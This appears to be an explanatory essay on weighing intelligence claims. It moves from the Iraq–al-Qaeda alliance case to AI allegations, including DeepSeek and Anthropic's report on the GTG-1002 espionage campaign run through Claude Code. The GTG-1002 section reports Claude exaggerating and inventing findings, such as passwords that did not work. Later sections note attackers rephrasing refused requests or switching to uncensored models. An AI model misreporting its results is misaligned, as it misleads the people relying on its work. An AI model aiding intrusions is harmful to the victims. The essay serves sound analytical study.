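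The other lead involved a real contact. In January 2000 an Iraqi named Ahmad Hikmat Shakir met another future hijacker at Kuala Lumpur airport and shared a taxi with him to a hotel. Shakir had got his job, helping Arab visitors at the airport, through an employee of the Iraqi embassy. Airport greeters did not normally ride into town with passengers, so the CIA had reason to look into it. After Shakir's arrest in 2002, a foreign intelligence service working with the CIA reported that it had found no link between him and any intelligence service or terrorist operation.

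### The Pentagon's rival assessment

Some officials thought the CIA was being too cautious. In the summer of 2002, staff working for Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, reviewed the intelligence again and prepared their own briefing. They described a "mature, symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda and listed the Prague meeting as a known contact. They presented it to Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, then to Tenet, and in September to senior White House staff.

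One slide in the briefing described supposed errors in the CIA's reasoning. Feith's staff accused the intelligence agencies of demanding proof that would satisfy a court, of underestimating how hard Iraq and al-Qaeda would work to hide their relationship, and of assuming too readily that a secular dictator and religious extremists would never cooperate. The last criticism had some merit, since enemies sometimes work together against a common opponent. But the staff left the slide out when they briefed Tenet, who was best placed to answer it.

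The Pentagon's Inspector General reviewed the episode in February 2007. He found that Feith's office had given senior officials an intelligence assessment without making clear that it differed from the agencies' consensus, and that the available intelligence did not fully support some of its conclusions. He called this inappropriate, though neither illegal nor unauthorised. Feith replied that his staff had been criticising the CIA's work, as policymakers should, not producing intelligence of their own.

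Policymakers need to be able to challenge intelligence, but the briefing was weak because it treated the length of its list of reports as evidence. In October 2003 Feith sent the Senate committee a memo whose annex set out reported contacts in about 50 numbered points, and a magazine that obtained it declared the case closed. Fifty reports of meetings with unknown content show only that people reportedly met, and some of the reports may describe the same meeting or come from the same source.

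### Al-Libi's testimony

The most alarming claim was that Iraq had agreed to train two al-Qaeda associates in the use of chemical or biological weapons from December 2000. It came from a prisoner, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a Libyan who had run a training camp in Afghanistan. Pakistani forces captured him in late 2001 and handed him to the Americans, who later sent him to Egypt for interrogation. If true, his claim would have meant much more than any number of meetings, because governments don't teach such skills to groups they barely know.

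In February 2002, DIA analysts noted that al-Libi could not name the Iraqis involved, the materials or the place, and they thought he was probably misleading his questioners on purpose. The CIA still considered the report credible in January 2003, but its analysts warned that because the two men had never come back from Iraq, al-Libi could not know whether they had received any training.

Much of this caution disappeared as officials repeated the story. Secretary of State Colin Powell told it at length to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Six days later Tenet told senators in open session that Iraq had trained two al-Qaeda associates in poisons and gases. In a closed session the previous September he had warned that details on training were second-hand or came from sources of varying reliability, but he did not repeat the warning in public. The intelligence agencies' joint estimate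 on threats to the United States also included the claim and attributed it to "one detainee". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence knew of no detainee other than al-Libi who had discussed the subject.

Al-Libi withdrew the story in January 2004. He told the CIA that he had started inventing things after American questioners threatened to send him to another country. He said that his foreign interrogators later shut him in a box about 50 centimetres across for some 17 hours and then punched him for 15 minutes. After that he made up a story about three al-Qaeda members going to Iraq to learn about nuclear weapons. When the interrogators asked about biological weapons, he could not invent anything because he did not understand the term. The foreign government denied pressuring him.

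If al-Libi's account of the interrogation is true, his testimony was nearly worthless even before he withdrew it. When interrogators beat a prisoner until he describes a link, he will describe one whether or not it exists, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. His withdrawal does not prove that there was no link. The CIA said it could not tell which of his statements were true, and Tenet later wrote in his memoirs: "He clearly lied. We just don't know when." Testimony that unreliable should leave the odds of a link where they were before he spoke. The pre-war case for weapons training had depended largely on him.

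### The Habbush letter

In December 2003 the Sunday Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported on a handwritten letter that seemed to settle the matter. It was dated 1 July 2001, addressed to Saddam, and bore the signature of Tahir Jalil Habbush, the head of Iraqi intelligence. According to the letter, Iraqi officers had hosted Atta in Baghdad for a three-day work programme and found him ready to lead an attack on targets they had agreed with him. The letter also mentioned a shipment from Niger, apparently of uranium. Ayad Allawi, a member of Iraq's new governing council who later became prime minister, said it was genuine.

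A genuine letter like this would be strong evidence of coordination, but there were good reasons to think it was a forgery. Newsweek reported that the FBI had traced Atta's movements around the United States throughout that spring and summer, and that his only trip abroad, to Spain, began after the date on the letter. A spokesman for the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that had promoted claims of an alliance, called the letter nonsense. The letter was also suspiciously convenient because, though short, it supported two of the war's most disputed claims.

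Forgers were active in Iraq at the time. The Senate committee described three sets of fake Iraqi intelligence documents about dealings between the regime and Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a jihadist leader who had spent part of 2002 in Baghdad. The risk of forgery limits how much any document like this letter can prove. Suppose, again with an invented number, that such a letter had a 5 per cent chance of appearing even if no alliance existed. The letter's likelihood ratio could then be no higher than 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, and the conflict with Atta's travel records would push it much lower.

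Nobody has established who wrote the Habbush letter. In 2008 the journalist Ron Suskind alleged that the White House had ordered the CIA to forge it. The CIA denied this, as did Tenet and the two other CIA officials at the centre of his account. John Conyers, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, looked into the allegation. In 2009 he called the letter an apparent forgery, but he could not identify who was behind it.

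### What investigators concluded

In its July 2004 report, the bipartisan 9/11 Commission described friendly contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda. It cited reports that Iraqi officials had offered bin Laden a safe haven in 1999 and that he had declined. But the commissioners had seen no evidence that the contacts ever developed into "a collaborative operational relationship", or that Iraq had helped with any attack on the United States. A month earlier, their staff had written that the contacts did not appear to have led to a "collaborative relationship". Adding "operational" narrowed the denial, since two parties can help each other without running operations together.

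By 2006 the Senate committee could compare the pre-war reports with captured files and interviews with Iraqi prisoners. Investigators had confirmed only one of the meetings in the pre-war assessments, between bin Laden and Faruq Hijazi, a senior Iraqi intelligence officer, in Sudan in 1995. Hijazi told his questioners that bin Laden had asked for an office in Iraq, Chinese sea mines, military training and broadcasts of a radical Saudi preacher's speeches. Saddam, who had ordered Hijazi only to listen, refused the office, the mines and the training but was willing to consider the broadcasts. Hijazi's superiors told him not to see bin Laden again.

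Investigators also learned that an al-Qaeda envoy had travelled to Baghdad in 1998 and 2002, visits that analysts had not reported before the war. Saddam refused to see him both times. That brings the confirmed contacts to three in about a decade. Al-Qaeda initiated all of them, and the committee found no sign that Iraq had given it material or operational help. This record fits al-Qaeda seeking a partnership that Iraq declined.

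Before the Iraq War, analysts knew that Iraqi intelligence had people inside Ansar al-Islam, a Kurdish jihadist group with links to al-Qaeda, but could not tell whether they were there to help the group or to spy on it. The Senate committee concluded that they were spying. An investigator could similarly mistake an AI agent on a criminal forum for a collaborator if a security company had put it there to collect information.

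Zarqawi's stay in Baghdad had also looked suspicious, because the CIA assumed that Iraqi intelligence could find him if it wanted to. Captured files showed that a special committee had tried to find him and failed. However, when Iraqi officers arrested a man whom a foreign government suspected of involvement in the murder of an American diplomat, Saddam ordered the man's release. The murder was linked to Zarqawi's network. A former Iraqi officer believed that Saddam wanted the man to fight American forces when they invaded.

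The Washington Examiner's *How Bad Is the Senate Intelligence Report?* attacked the evidence for the committee's conclusion that Saddam had resisted working with Islamists, and noted that a newspaper run by his son had called bin Laden "an Arab and Islamic hero" in 1998. The criticism of the sources is partly fair. Much of the evidence came from Saddam and his officials, who had reason to deny an alliance, and the committee acknowledged that it could not confirm everything they said. A captured handwritten document about the 1995 meeting, which the DIA believed to be authentic, also mentions leaving open the possibility of further cooperation. But neither the newspaper's praise nor openness to cooperation shows that the two sides ever reached an agreement.

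White House spokesman Tony Snow defended the pre-war case by saying that members of both parties had seen the intelligence in 2002 and 2003 and had come to the same conclusions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate: Hussein Wasn't Allied With Al Qaeda*. Their agreement may explain why officials believed Hussein and Al Qaeda were linked, but it adds little evidence of a link because both parties had relied on the same intelligence.

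### What the captured documents contained

The regime's archive was a better test than its officials' memories. Woods and Lacey (2007), in *Saddam and Terrorism*, screened more than 600,000 captured documents and several thousand hours of recordings for the US military. They found no "smoking gun", which they defined as a direct connection between Saddam's Iraq and al-Qaeda, but they found strong evidence that Iraq had supported other terrorist groups, in some cases for decades.

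A 1993 memo from Iraqi intelligence to Saddam Hussein lists groups the service worked with. One was the Palestine Liberation Front, which had an office in Baghdad and carried out operations against American interests on Iraq's instructions during the 1991 Gulf War. Another was Egyptian Islamic Jihad, which had agreed with Iraq on a plan for attacks on Egypt's government. A party led by the Afghan warlord Gulbuddin Hekmatyar relied on Iraqi money. Other files record passports for members of terrorist groups, training courses for Palestinian fighters and payments to the families of suicide bombers. Files like these are evidence of much more than contact, because they record what each side gave the other and expected in return.

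The nearest thing to a link with al-Qaeda involved the Army of Muhammad, a group in Bahrain. In July 2001 an Iraqi agent reported that the group was "under the wings of bin Laden" and planned to attack American targets. He later wrote that the group wanted Iraq's help and that the local Iraqi station had orders to deal with it according to existing priorities. Woods and Lacey took this as a sign that Saddam would support groups he knew to be part of al-Qaeda if their aims suited him. This is good evidence that Iraq was willing to help, but the memos they quote do not record it giving the group anything.

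People took very different messages from the same study. The New York Sun's *Report Details Saddam's Terrorist Ties* emphasised that Saddam had worked with known al-Qaeda affiliates, while others stressed that the study found no conclusive evidence of a direct link to al-Qaeda. The Federation of American Scientists reported both findings in *DoD Report on Captured Iraqi Documents* (2008) and posted all five volumes of the study online, which the Pentagon had declined to do.

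The word "affiliates" can hide a weak step in the argument. Egyptian Islamic Jihad became part of al-Qaeda, but years after the 1993 memo. If Iraq supported a group that later joined bin Laden, that would not show that Iraq was working with bin Laden. Claims about AI can go wrong in the same way. A gang may use an AI tool whose developer once worked with a second gang, but that does not connect the two gangs, much less show that the tool is coordinating with either one.

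Woods and Lacey compared Saddam's regime and al-Qaeda to the Cali and Medellín drug cartels, rivals that cooperated when it suited them. They argued that the regime and al-Qaeda had increased the danger of terrorism by recruiting from the same population and attacking the same enemy, even without a common cause. That was a reason to worry about Saddam's support for terrorism, but it was not an alliance with al-Qaeda.

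### When missing proof is to be expected

Defenders of the alliance claim explained the lack of proof by arguing that partners in a secret relationship try not to leave evidence. Feith's staff made a version of this argument in their briefing. People make it about AI systems too, since a capable AI working with criminals would presumably try to hide it.

The argument is sometimes right, and likelihood ratios show when. Suppose a search would miss a real alliance 90 per cent of the time, and would always find nothing if there were no alliance. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and barely changes the odds. If the search would miss a real alliance only 30 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.3, and odds of 1 to 4 fall to about 1 to 13. These numbers are also invented.

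Failing to find an agreement is weak evidence that none exists when the search was unlikely to find one. American agencies were in this position before the invasion of Iraq, when they had few sources close to Saddam or bin Laden. The absence of a known agreement became stronger evidence once investigators had the Iraqi archive, because Saddam's officials wrote down even their most incriminating activities. Woods and Lacey describe paperwork for a car bomb that included an inspection certificate and a one-month warranty. A government that kept such records would probably have left some trace of a working alliance with al-Qaeda.

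The archive could not completely rule out an alliance. Iraqi officials had hidden or destroyed some files, and coalition forces had accidentally destroyed others. By August 2006 only about 15 per cent of the captured documents had English translations, although researchers could search descriptions of all of them. Senior Iraqis said that Saddam had become more worried about his security after American and British air strikes in December 1998, and Woods and Lacey noted that fewer meetings were recorded as a result. These gaps make the lack of evidence for an alliance less significant, but they are not evidence that one existed.

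American analysts made that last mistake about Iraq's weapons programmes. They took their failure to find clear evidence of chemical or biological weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well, and no search can disprove a claim defended in that way. They had some reason to suspect concealment, because Iraq had hidden weapons in the early 1990s. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that they lacked clear evidence of either the weapons or a vigorous effort to hide them, and had used each assumption to support the other.

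How much a record of contacts can show about an AI system depends on where the exchanges would have taken place. If a gang could have reached the AI only through one company's servers, and the company has complete records, finding nothing there is strong evidence against coordination. If the gang could have run an open-weight model on its own computers, the company's records would be empty whether or not the two had coordinated, and investigators would need to search those computers. Anyone who expects a secret partnership to leave no trace should say before the search which records could expose it. Otherwise, they could easily dismiss an empty result afterwards as something a clever AI would have arranged.

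## How far intelligence claims can be relied on

Most people who hear that an AI system is helping a hostile group have no records to search. They must decide how much weight to give a statement from an official or a company. Intelligence agencies face the same problem with informants and have developed grading systems to deal with it.

### Grading a source and its information

The best-known system for grading intelligence reports is the Admiralty scale, which British naval intelligence developed around the start of the Second World War. NATO forces still use a version of it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information.

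| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The analyst should choose the letter and the number separately. A source with an excellent record can pass on a wild rumour, which might be graded A5, and a habitual liar can report something that others confirm, which would be E1. F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for judging, as with a first-time informant, and should not be read as low grades. The grade also has to stay with the information when others repeat it. Officials repeated al-Libi's false testimony without the DIA's doubts about him.

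*Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, 2019) argues that scales like those that grade a source's reliability by letter hide subjective judgement rather than guide it. A source's reliability depends on the subject. An AI company may know exactly which commands its model ran but much less about who employed the person giving the instructions, so a single grade for the company would be misleading.

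Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues later tested how professional intelligence analysts interpret the grades, in *Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy* (2023). Their two experiments had 25 and 27 participants. Each analyst estimated the probability that information was accurate for all 72 combinations of letter, number and two secrecy classifications. The analysts judged ten of the combinations twice, to check whether their answers were consistent.

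When the two grades were similar, the analysts were fairly consistent. The further apart the grades were, the less the analysts agreed with one another or with their own earlier answers. The secrecy classification made no significant difference to their estimates. The samples were small, and in real work analysts would also see the information itself. Still, a surprising claim from a respectable source would get the kind of mixed grades that the analysts judged least consistently.

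### Probability and confidence

American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards for written analysis. The 2015 version assigns a probability range to each pair of terms for likelihood.

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
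| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

A confidence level is a separate rating of how well the evidence supports a judgement. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen heads about half the time can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. An analyst with one untested informant might think an attack 80 per cent likely but have low confidence in that figure, because the next report could change it. The directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

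American intelligence assessments often carry a note explaining that high confidence generally means good information from several sources, and that the judgement may still be wrong. In October 2002 the agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. Agencies can also have different levels of confidence in the same judgement. In January 2017 the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump's election chances, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. Readers cannot work out from these ratings what probability each agency would have given.

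Readers cannot treat "high confidence" as a probability of 90 or 95 per cent when applying Bayes' rule. If they need a number, they have to ask the analyst for one, and they should also ask how many separate sources support it.

### How often analysts are right

*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts with what later happened. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa and, unusually, gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts.

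The researchers measured two kinds of accuracy. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The analysts were very good at this, and their forecasts accounted for about 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. Calibration is whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. The analysts were also well calibrated. Their main fault was underconfidence, meaning that their probabilities were closer to 50 per cent than their skill justified. Underconfidence was worse on hard questions and those that mattered most for policy.

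This is encouraging about intelligence analysis but less useful for judging a claim about a secret partnership. The forecasts came from one unit, which Barnes had managed, and its use of numbers may have made it better than most. The analysts were also predicting events that everyone could later observe. A judgement that a particular government ordered a cyberattack may never be checked this way, because the accused rarely confess and few cases reach trial. Without a record of which past attributions were right or wrong, nobody can say how often a "high confidence" one is correct.

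### The allegation against DeepSeek

In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had "willingly provided" help to China's armed forces and intelligence services and would "likely" keep doing so. The official said the help went beyond access to the models DeepSeek publishes for anyone to download, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

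The official also alleged that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus and had provided technology services to research institutions of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. According to the official, procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry mentioned the company more than 150 times, and it had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round American controls on advanced chips. Reuters could not verify the procurement data, and the official would not say whether DeepSeek had managed to evade the controls.

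Outsiders offered evidence at the time only on the chip allegation, and they disagreed. Nvidia, which makes the chips, said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DeepSeek also had some of the banned H100s.

An outside reader using the Admiralty scale would almost certainly have to rate the official F (reliability cannot be judged). Reuters knew who the official was, and the official's seniority suggests access to secret information, but the public has no record of this person's earlier claims to check. The information itself might rate a 3 (possibly true). If the official was using "likely" as the directive defines it, the official was putting the chance of future support at 55 to 80 per cent. The official introduced the claim about past support with "we understand", which gives neither a probability nor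 a confidence level.

NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that a State Department spokesperson repeated the accusation almost word for word in October 2025. The repetition showed that the department stood behind the accusation, but it did not add a second source. News stories about DeepSeek then kept referring to the June interview. Someone searching in 2026 would have found the accusation in many places, most of which traced back to one unnamed official.

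Reuters later found new evidence in about a dozen 2025 tenders from PLA-linked organisations that mentioned DeepSeek models, according to Taiwan News (2025). The tenders are good evidence that parts of the Chinese military wanted the models. They do little to support the word "willingly", because an army can download a published model without the developer's help or knowledge.

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that China's military later used. Nellis (2026) reports in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* that Moolenaar relied on documents from Nvidia. If helping to make a model that an army later adopts counted as supporting that army, Nvidia would be guilty too, so the accusation against DeepSeek has to involve more than that.

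The strongest sign that the government has further evidence is that a committee of several agencies approved DeepSeek in 2025 for the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American goods. The government then held back that listing and more than 100 others to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, sources told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026). Officials who could see classified material had apparently found the case good enough to act on, and the delay does not show that they changed their minds. But the public cannot see the evidence that persuaded them, or tell whether it concerned military support or the alleged chip smuggling.

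Republic World's *US Lawmakers Urge Pentagon To Add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to List of Firms* (2025) describes a letter from nine Republican lawmakers who wanted DeepSeek on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Two court rulings from 2026 show that outsiders may be able to check little of the reasoning behind that list. Clough's *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court held that the Pentagon had denied due process to Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, but left the company on the list. The same court found "no publicly stated rationale" for one part of the case against the drone maker DJI, because the Pentagon had blacked out every word of it. The secrecy did not mean that the whole case was weak, since DJI lost three of its four main arguments, as RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Forced Back Into Court Over Secret Evidence*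 (2026) notes.

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order banning DeepSeek products from civilian federal agencies. Its reasons included that the company's servers are in China and that Chinese authorities might be able to reach sensitive American data, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. Both are reasons to keep government data away from DeepSeek even if the company has never helped the PLA.

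DeepSeek has not publicly answered the central accusation. It did not respond to Reuters' questions about its privacy practices and chips in June 2025, or about military uses of its AI that October, when China's defence ministry also did not respond, DroneXL (2025) reports. China's foreign ministry objected in general terms in June 2026, accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Spared For Now*. None of this makes the accusation much more or less likely to be true, because a Chinese company would have reasons to avoid discussing the country's military with foreign reporters either way.

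The public evidence makes it very likely that Chinese military bodies have sought to use DeepSeek's models. It is plausible that the company willingly gives them further help, but the public evidence for this is still mostly the government's own claims.

### The company and its model

Even if the official was right, the accusation is about people at DeepSeek and is not evidence that its model has a secret loyalty to the Chinese state. DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to the company, so the company's relationship with Beijing matters a great deal to anyone using it. If someone instead downloads the model and runs it on a disconnected computer, the company receives nothing, and the remaining worry is what might be in the model itself. The American ban covers both cases, along with other firms' products developed using DeepSeek. Such a broad ban may be sensible caution, but it is not evidence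 that the model works against its users.

Anthropic later alleged, in September 2026, that DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's model, and collected the answers for training. It said the requests included work on a case-management system for a Chinese police force and working passwords for a Russian government database. The police work is more evidence that state bodies use DeepSeek, but a careful partner of China's security services would not have handed such work to an American competitor. DeepSeek could still have been helping the state in other ways. Anthropic is also a competitor with its own dispute with DeepSeek.

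### Anthropic's account of GTG-1002

Government analysts have a common standard for wording their claims, whereas companies choose their own wording. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its coding assistant, Claude Code, in what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. It named the hackers GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people it has caught abusing AI.

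Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected it in mid-September and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by describing breaches of at least 30 organisations, which confuses targets with victims.

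Anthropic's 13-page report calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving a confidence level or explaining how Anthropic knew. Anthropic did express "high confidence" in its announcement, which The Stack quoted. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. He also said the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He added that he could not reveal everything.

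The overlap with earlier hackers could be the strongest of this evidence, but its value depends on details that Anthropic did not publish. A distinctive server that only one group had ever used would be much stronger evidence than a rented one, which passes from one customer to another. The working hours are weaker evidence because they suggest only that the hackers had office jobs, possibly with a private contractor, and several other countries share China's time zone. Hackers can also fake their hours, though doing so throughout a busy operation would take discipline.

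Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own system than to use an American one whose owner was watching. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that they wanted the best tool they could get. Anthropic's later cases fit this. In one, a local Chinese state security bureau used Claude for daily reports on dissidents and turned the method into a staff manual. But those cases also rely on Anthropic's own attributions. In September 2026, Anthropic called the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is weaker than its original wording. It gave no reason for the change, which may be only loose drafting.

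Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based the figure on the speed and number of requests and on patterns of activity. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, several a second, which is faster than anyone could type them.

That speed proves the attack was automated, but not that an AI carried it out, since an ordinary script can also send several requests a second. Anthropic had better evidence than speed because it could read what Claude was asked to do and what it produced. But it did not publish a list of tasks or explain how it had counted them, and Claude's percentage of the work depends on the counting method. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack. Claude's share was between 86 and 99 per cent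 if measured by time, but zero if only the decision to attack is counted.

The estimate also appears to leave out the work of building the system that fed tasks to Claude, which people did and which Klein called the hardest part. Claude could also do 80 to 90 per cent of the tasks without getting all of them right. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The figure is therefore a reasonable rough description of who did the hands-on work, but it would be wrong as a measure of the AI's control or its contribution to success.

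### The missing indicators

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this. These are technical traces, such as file fingerprints and network addresses, that other organisations can look for on their own systems. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on, and that the techniques were standard ones existing tools already detect. According to The Stack, another specialist, who writes as djnn, objected that readers could verify very little of the report.

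Klein answered that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others under sharing agreements, but did not want to publish them. There are respectable reasons for this. Publishing addresses reveals to the hackers what investigators have found, and some traces could identify victims who have not come forward. The group also relied mostly on freely available tools, so the same traces would appear on the computers of many legitimate security testers.

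Sharing information privately can protect the organisations that receive it, but it doesn't help anyone else judge the claim. The recipients could have confirmed parts of the claim publicly, for example by reporting that they had found the same servers in their own records. Anthropic's report does not cite any such confirmation.

The critics may have expected too much from indicators, however. A list of addresses could have helped a victim confirm a break-in, and might have let other researchers connect it to known Chinese hackers, but it could not have shown that Claude did most of the work. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for evidence better suited to that question. According to CyberScoop, she wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, and to know how often people had to step in.

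Outsiders could check more of the evidence in a report published a month earlier by the security company Volexity, which released indicators for a group it believed to be linked to China. But Volexity had to infer from the outside that the hackers were using AI, while Anthropic could read its model's own records and so was much better placed to know that an AI took part. Volexity had a high degree of confidence in its inference, citing the hackers' nonsensical decisions, their pace and the variety of their campaigns, but it warned that no single piece of evidence could settle the matter.

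### Whether the MITRE entry is confirmation

The campaign now has an entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques that many defenders use. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs it, describes GTG-1002 as an espionage actor with a "likely China nexus" and sorts its activities into standard categories, such as scanning for weaknesses or creating a hidden account. djnn had found such a classification missing from Anthropic's report, and it makes the campaign easier to compare with others.

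The ATT&CK entry does not independently confirm what happened. Its descriptions closely follow Anthropic's account, including the same flaw, kinds of target and division of labour between Claude and its operators. The overview cites two references, but every technique in the entry is sourced only to the first. The entry contains no new victim, server or piece of malware. MITRE compiles ATT&CK largely from published reports, so it would probably have written much the same entry if Anthropic had been mistaken about who the hackers were, which makes the likelihood ratio for that part of the claim close to 1.

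The entry adds a little support to the report, since MITRE's staff took it seriously enough to catalogue it. MITRE's phrase "likely China nexus" is more cautious than Anthropic's wording because it could include a private contractor or a criminal group.

Independent confirmation would have to come from someone with separate access to the facts. A victim could describe the break-in from its own logs, or another security company could report the same servers from its own customers' networks. A government could attribute the campaign using its own intelligence, but one that relied on Anthropic's information would just repeat the claim with more authority.

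### Anthropic's attributions in September 2026

Anthropic's next major report on misuse is more careful in its claims. It covers dozens of operations and attributes them with varying confidence. Anthropic had high confidence that an influence campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood was linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, whom the campaign's planning file named as intended recipients. It had medium confidence that a system for monitoring Chinese dissidents was the work of a government contractor. It declined to attribute a Chinese-language project on anti-torpedo weapons to a specific organisation.

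A confidence level applies only to the exact statement it is attached to. Anthropic had low confidence that a person trying to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer. It stated the link to China without a rating, so it would be wrong to report that "Anthropic had low confidence in the China attribution." Anthropic also uses the three levels without defining them, so its "high" may not mean what it would mean to an American intelligence agency.

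Several of the attributions are easier to check than the one for GTG-1002. Anthropic matched text that Claude had written for Russian state media to published posts, including an identical one from Sputnik Africa. Anyone can look up the post, though only Anthropic can prove that Claude wrote it first. For many of the hacking cases, Anthropic published network addresses, domain names or malware names, which it had not done in 2025.

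Some cases also began with evidence from outside the company. All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. OpenAI supplied the tip that led to a network of fake political posts in Kenya. An attribution deserves more weight when two organisations reach it from different records than when one repeats the other's conclusion.

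Anthropic also did not assume that whoever benefited from a campaign was behind it. One man in Bangladesh produced hundreds of false stories that favoured the Awami League, a political party, but Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid him. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that often supported the Congolese government's position, and Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed it. In both cases, an investigator who made that assumption could have named the wrong culprit.

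One of the cases weakens an argument Klein used about GTG-1002. A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, spied on foreign government networks and collected military documents in line with the state's intelligence priorities. Two of its operators were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for jobs at a security company. They may have been working for the state, but Anthropic did not name a sponsor. If students can choose the targets a spy agency would want, such targets are weaker evidence that an agency is in charge.

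### Evidence from the attackers' own files

Cisco Talos instead drew its conclusions from prompt logs and other files that attackers had left behind, so it could see material from several companies' AI tools and from uncensored models that no provider was monitoring. In one case, a Spanish-speaking criminal gave up on a model that kept refusing requests and switched to an uncensored one. The first model's provider could have seen the refusals, but not the successful attacks that followed.

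Talos was cautious about what it inferred from language. It had medium confidence that the person behind a password-stealing operation was a French speaker, because his working notes were in French and his instruction file recorded that he spoke French to the assistant. In another case, a hacker who had installed cryptocurrency-mining software on strangers' computers wrote to his AI assistant in colloquial Turkish. Talos considered this strong evidence that he spoke Turkish but weaker evidence that he lived in Turkey, and noted that language alone cannot establish nationality.

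The Turkish speaker used AI throughout his servers, but Talos did not claim that AI had built the cryptocurrency software, because the recovered conversations did not connect the two. An investigator who found a criminal tool and an AI assistant on the same machine could easily have assumed that the assistant had built the tool.

The files are also a biased sample, because they come from people careless enough to leave them where researchers could find them. They may contain lies too. One man told his AI assistant that some 50 million email addresses belonged to former users of his own website, and the assistant accepted this. Talos compared the claim with old forum complaints and domain records, which showed that the site had a history of harvesting the address books of people who joined. A prompt log is good evidence of what someone told an AI, but researchers still need to check whether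 it was true.

### What AI companies can see and what they stand to gain

An AI company can see an operation while its organisers are still planning it. A social media company usually finds fake accounts only after they start posting, but Anthropic can sometimes read the instructions for creating them. It can also see which requests its model refused and how the user rephrased them. Outside researchers have comparable access only if the company shares its records or the attackers leave theirs behind.

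Anthropic can see in detail how an operation uses Claude, but it cannot see the rest of the operation or what happens after material leaves its service. The builders of a surveillance system in Mali used Claude for the engineering but ran the finished product on local models, so banning the account did not shut the system down.

Even the requests an AI company can read may come from someone other than the account holder. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek, both Chinese AI companies, secretly passed customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot customer, probably connected to the PLA, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person and thought the work was going to Moonshot's own model, Kimi. An analyst could have concluded from the content of the requests alone that a Chinese soldier had chosen to use Claude, or blamed Moonshot's staff after seeing only the accounts.

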